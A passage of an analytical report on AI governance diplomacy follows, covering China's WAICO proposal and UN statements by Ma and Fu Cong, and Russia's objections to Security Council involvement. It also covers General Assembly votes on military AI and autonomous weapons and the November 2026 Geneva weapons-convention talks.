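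Critics also suspect that China wants to shape technical standards in its favour. A company whose products already fit a standard saves money, and countries that buy those products may find it expensive to change supplier later. In *Stacking the Deck*, a 2021 paper for the Asia Society Policy Institute, Daniel Russel, a former US assistant secretary of state, and Blake Berger described a state-led effort to use standards bodies and infrastructure projects abroad for commercial and geopolitical advantage. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy.

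When China first proposed WAICO, Ma said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Two months later he told the Council that the UN should be at the centre of such work. Caixin Global, a Chinese outlet, describes WAICO as outside the UN system and as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. The phrase "main channel" leaves room for others, and Britain and France use several of their own. But guidelines from 38 states in an organisation based in Shanghai would not have the legitimacy that China claims for the UN. This conflict would largely disappear if WAICO keeps to training and equipment, as Guo's remarks in November suggest it might.

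### Fu Cong's statements in 2026

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, repeated most of Ma's position at the Council's meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He argued that exclusive "small circles" and pressure to take sides would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which would endanger global security. He also said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

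Fu said more than Ma about safety. He asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks inside AI systems and risks from their use. On military AI, he opposed indiscriminate attacks and deliberate attacks on civilians, and wanted humans to keep the final decision. His remarks partly addressed the meeting's subject, the loss of control over advanced models. But he wanted a global framework with the UN as its main channel, and in Xinhua's account he gave the Council no task of its own.

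Fu also presented WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. That is defensible if only treaty organisations count, but governments have worked together in the Global Partnership on AI, now part of the OECD, since 2020. Kratsios took the opposite position to Fu's for the United States, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported.

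Reuters reported before the meeting that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council. 尚 and 谭 name only four invited speakers, none from a Chinese company, so the two firms seem not to have spoken. If they had, the Council could have asked them about the safety of Chinese models, a subject China's diplomats discuss only in general terms.

On 24 November Fu spoke again, at an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he said AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or drive escalation. He repeated Ma's warning about overstretching national security almost word for word, and again called the UN the main channel. He also opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their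 internal affairs. That fits a long-standing Chinese concern with foreign influence, which many governments with no AI industry of their own probably share.

### The deal with the United States

In September 2026 China also reached an arrangement with the United States on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls the arrangement "narrow" and distinguishes it from coalitions of like-minded states and from the UN's processes. The Center thinks all these efforts might eventually come together at the UN. The deal presumably covers how the two governments inform each other when something goes wrong, and places few limits on what either builds.

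China has made bilateral agreements on AI before. In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Working bilaterally is practical because the two countries have the most advanced AI industries and two of the largest militaries, and in an emergency they would need to reach each other within hours, which a meeting of 193 states can't arrange. Neither Ma nor Fu said that the UN should be the only channel. But the companies and governments most able to cause a serious accident are in these two countries, and the states that China says should have an equal voice had no part in the 2024 agreement.

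## Russia: objections to the Council, the summits and Western dominance

Russia agreed with China that a few Western countries dominate AI, but unlike China it wanted to keep the subject out of the Council. It was the only one of the four governments to dispute the premise of South Korea's questions. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy said it was too early for the Council to take up AI, and that states should discuss its military aspects in UN bodies open to all members.

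### Polyanskiy's argument

Polyanskiy warned that a race between geopolitical rivals to expand "a technology that is not yet fully known or controllable" could threaten humanity's existence, as an arms race can. The Russian state news agency TASS reported his remarks in *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*.

Polyanskiy also argued that AI as a general theme has no clear tie to the Council's mandate. That fits poorly with his warning about a contest as dangerous as an arms race, which would seem to be the Council's business. Article 26 of the UN Charter makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments, though it has hardly used that power. He presumably thought that an arms race should be dealt with in arms-control talks.

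He also objected to the Council's membership, saying that Western states are over-represented and could use the Council to entrench their technological lead. Western states are over-represented. Six of the fifteen members in September 2025 belonged to NATO, compared with about a sixth of all UN members, and no African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. But six votes are too few to adopt anything, and Russia can veto any resolution. The greater risk to Russia is that Western presidencies can use meetings and concept notes to frame the subject before other states have agreed on anything.

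His argument about timing is more persuasive. Bodies open to all states were already at work, and their members still disagreed about basic terms, including what counts as an autonomous weapon. If the Council acted first, its fifteen members could settle definitions that many more governments were still negotiating.

Polyanskiy added that these objections did not apply to a coordinating role for the UN as a whole. Russia differs here from the United States, which rejected centralised international control of AI altogether. Russia also insisted that the Scientific Panel keep to non-military matters, a limit the General Assembly had already set.

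Russia had raised these objections before. At Britain's meeting in July 2023, Polyanskiy said that AI needed a professional discussion among experts, which might take several years and had already started in specialised forums. Russia again opposed a general discussion in the Council at the American-led meeting of December 2024.

### The forums Russia prefers

Russia wants states to divide the subject among three bodies:

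- The Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies deals with how states behave in cyberspace, including cyberattacks that use AI. It is the permanent successor to a UN working group that finished in July 2025. Russia had pushed the first such group through the General Assembly in 2018, against American opposition.
- The expert group on autonomous weapons meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose five protocols ban or restrict arms such as blinding lasers and landmines.
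- The Disarmament Commission, in which all UN members sit, discusses general principles of disarmament in New York each spring. It took up emerging technologies in 2024, but it can only make recommendations.

All three bodies work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. They also leave a gap, because software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to an officer is neither a cyberattack nor necessarily an autonomous weapon. In Russia's scheme, the most obvious place for such software is the Disarmament Commission, which is the least able of the three to produce rules.

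### Who was at the summits

Polyanskiy objected that the meetings in Seoul, Bletchley and Paris left out much of the world. By Seoul he appears to have meant the REAIM summit of September 2024, not the AI summit that May, because he also objected to the word "responsible", which is in REAIM's name. Russia complains that states have never agreed on what the word means, so the organisers can decide whose use of AI counts as responsible. Yet Russia has accepted the word in the full title of the Global Mechanism, which includes the phrase "responsible State behaviour".

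The figures for the summits support part of his charge.

| Meeting | Endorsed the main text | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 countries | endorsed | not invited |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | all 28 countries present, and the EU | endorsed | absent |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | attended only | absent |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 of 96 countries present | attended only | absent |
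| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 countries and organisations | endorsed | did not endorse |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | did not endorse | did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | endorsed | apparently endorsed |

Russia's objection applies best to the Bletchley summit, where Britain gathered 28 of the UN's 193 members, only three of them African. It applies much less to the Paris summit, where more than a hundred countries sent people. About half the UN's members attended the REAIM summit in Seoul, which Kenya and Singapore co-hosted, after the organisers had held regional meetings in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Still, a guest at a summit has less influence than a member of a UN committee, because the hosts usually draft the text and the guests decide whether to sign it.

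The signatories also don't look like a Western bloc. China endorsed four of the seven texts. The United States refused to sign in Paris and in A Coruña, while Britain and France signed in A Coruña.

The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague, held a year after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its exclusion had little to do with the imbalance between rich and poor countries. India did receive a Russian delegation at the New Delhi summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. Russia seems to have endorsed the declaration there. If so, it objects less to summits themselves than to who runs them. Russia also signed up to China's WAICO, which, like REAIM, is not a UN body.

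### Votes in the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea partly met Russia's complaint in 2024, when they took military AI to the General Assembly. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), confirms that the Assembly had never considered the subject before and that states had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. In the Assembly, every member could amend the text and vote on it.

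Russia voted against General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI. In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, only North Korea joined Russia in opposing it, while Belarus, Iran and four others abstained, the United Nations reported. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

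The 2025 follow-up resolution asked for very little. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate presented its main new element as three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, with no fixed endpoint. Russia opposed this resolution as well. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the United States had by then joined Russia in opposition. Both countries also voted against a companion resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

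The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, in a separate series of resolutions that Austria leads. The table shows how all four states voted on both subjects.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Russia | China | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164–5–8 | against | abstained | for | for |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (Assembly) | 166–3–15 | against | abstained | for | for |
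| Military AI, 79/239, 2024 (Assembly) | 159–2–5 | against | for | for | for |
| Autonomous weapons, 80/57, 2025 (Assembly) | 164–6–7 | against | probably abstained | for | for |
| Military AI, 2025 (committee) | five against | against | probably for | for | for |

Accounts of these votes often name only the opponents and abstainers, so some of the votes "for" are inferences, though fairly safe ones. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, gives the 2023 total in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and Computer Weekly gives the names. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the opponents and abstainers for 2024, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the total for resolution 80/57. In 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according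 to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

China's abstentions fit the narrow ban it has proposed, but they weaken Ma's appeal to prevent such weapons from emerging. Britain and France voted for the resolutions, which committed them to little.

Some other countries in or near the war in Ukraine share Russia's wariness of limits. Ukraine abstained in 2024, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. Both armies are making their drones more autonomous, and neither would want to give up an advantage that the other might keep.

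### Geneva in 2026

The expert group on autonomous weapons finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026, after a week of hard bargaining. The Washington Post reported that Russia and the United States had blocked preparations for a binding agreement and had passages on human control removed from the text. The newspaper also wrote that the text changed so fast that smaller delegations became disoriented.

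Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defended this in *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (Leonov, 2026), an article for the news site Lenta.ru. He told Leonov that the two countries had been removing value judgements and bringing the text into line with the existing laws of war. Everyone values human dignity, he said, but he asked how a group of government experts could turn it into treaty provisions. That is a fair question about drafting, but it doesn't explain why Russia also resisted specific prohibitions two months later.

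In the Council on 23 September, Russia cited the group's report as proof that the Geneva talks worked. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a dispatch by a Russian legal news agency, reports the speech by Alexander Repkin, a deputy permanent representative. Repkin repeated the charge that Western members might use the Council to impose their approach, and complained of closed-door summits on "responsible" military AI. He criticised France for considering only AI's risks, and said the technology could also be reliable, safe and fast. He said governments should decide for themselves how to keep humans in control, for example by limiting a system's types of target, where it operates and for how long, or by making sure that people can switch it off.

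Repkin also said that the report contained a working definition of autonomous weapons and shared understandings of how international law applies to them. If so, Polyanskiy's point about timing had become weaker, because states had made progress on the basic terms and the next step was to decide whether to write rules.

They met to decide this at a conference of the parties to the Convention from 16 to 20 November. On 22 October, a group of 50 states, including France, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Britain did not join them, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story, reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed.

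Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Friday the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed.

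The parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result a failure, but Reuters also reported that Russian opposition had weakened the agreement. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that a protocol at least remained possible. Løvold writes that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said in the corridors that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

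### Equal participation or a right to block

Russia's critics think it likes these forums because it can block their decisions, while Russia says it likes them because every state can take part as an equal. Repkin told the Council that consensus makes decisions more effective and ensures that states take each member's interests into account.

This argument has some merit, because a ban that the main military powers reject does not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. States negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions outside the Convention, and Russia, China and the United States have joined neither. Consensus also protects small countries, which can block a text as easily as Russia can.

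But Russia's stated reason, equal participation, cannot explain its votes in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat and a vote. The Convention has 128 parties, so at least 65 UN members have no vote in the Geneva talks that Russia prefers. Russia can be outvoted in the Assembly but has a veto in Geneva, which it used in November to remove the word "negotiate". Its wish to keep that veto therefore explains its record on military AI better than equal participation does. The United States has a similar interest and has lately voted similarly.

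Russia has been willing to proceed without consensus on civilian AI. In November 2026 it submitted its own resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The committee adopted it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), so fewer than half of the states that took part supported it. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, which leaves out military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy representative, said that its supporters wanted a digital future without the diktat of a few countries and corporations, and accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions.
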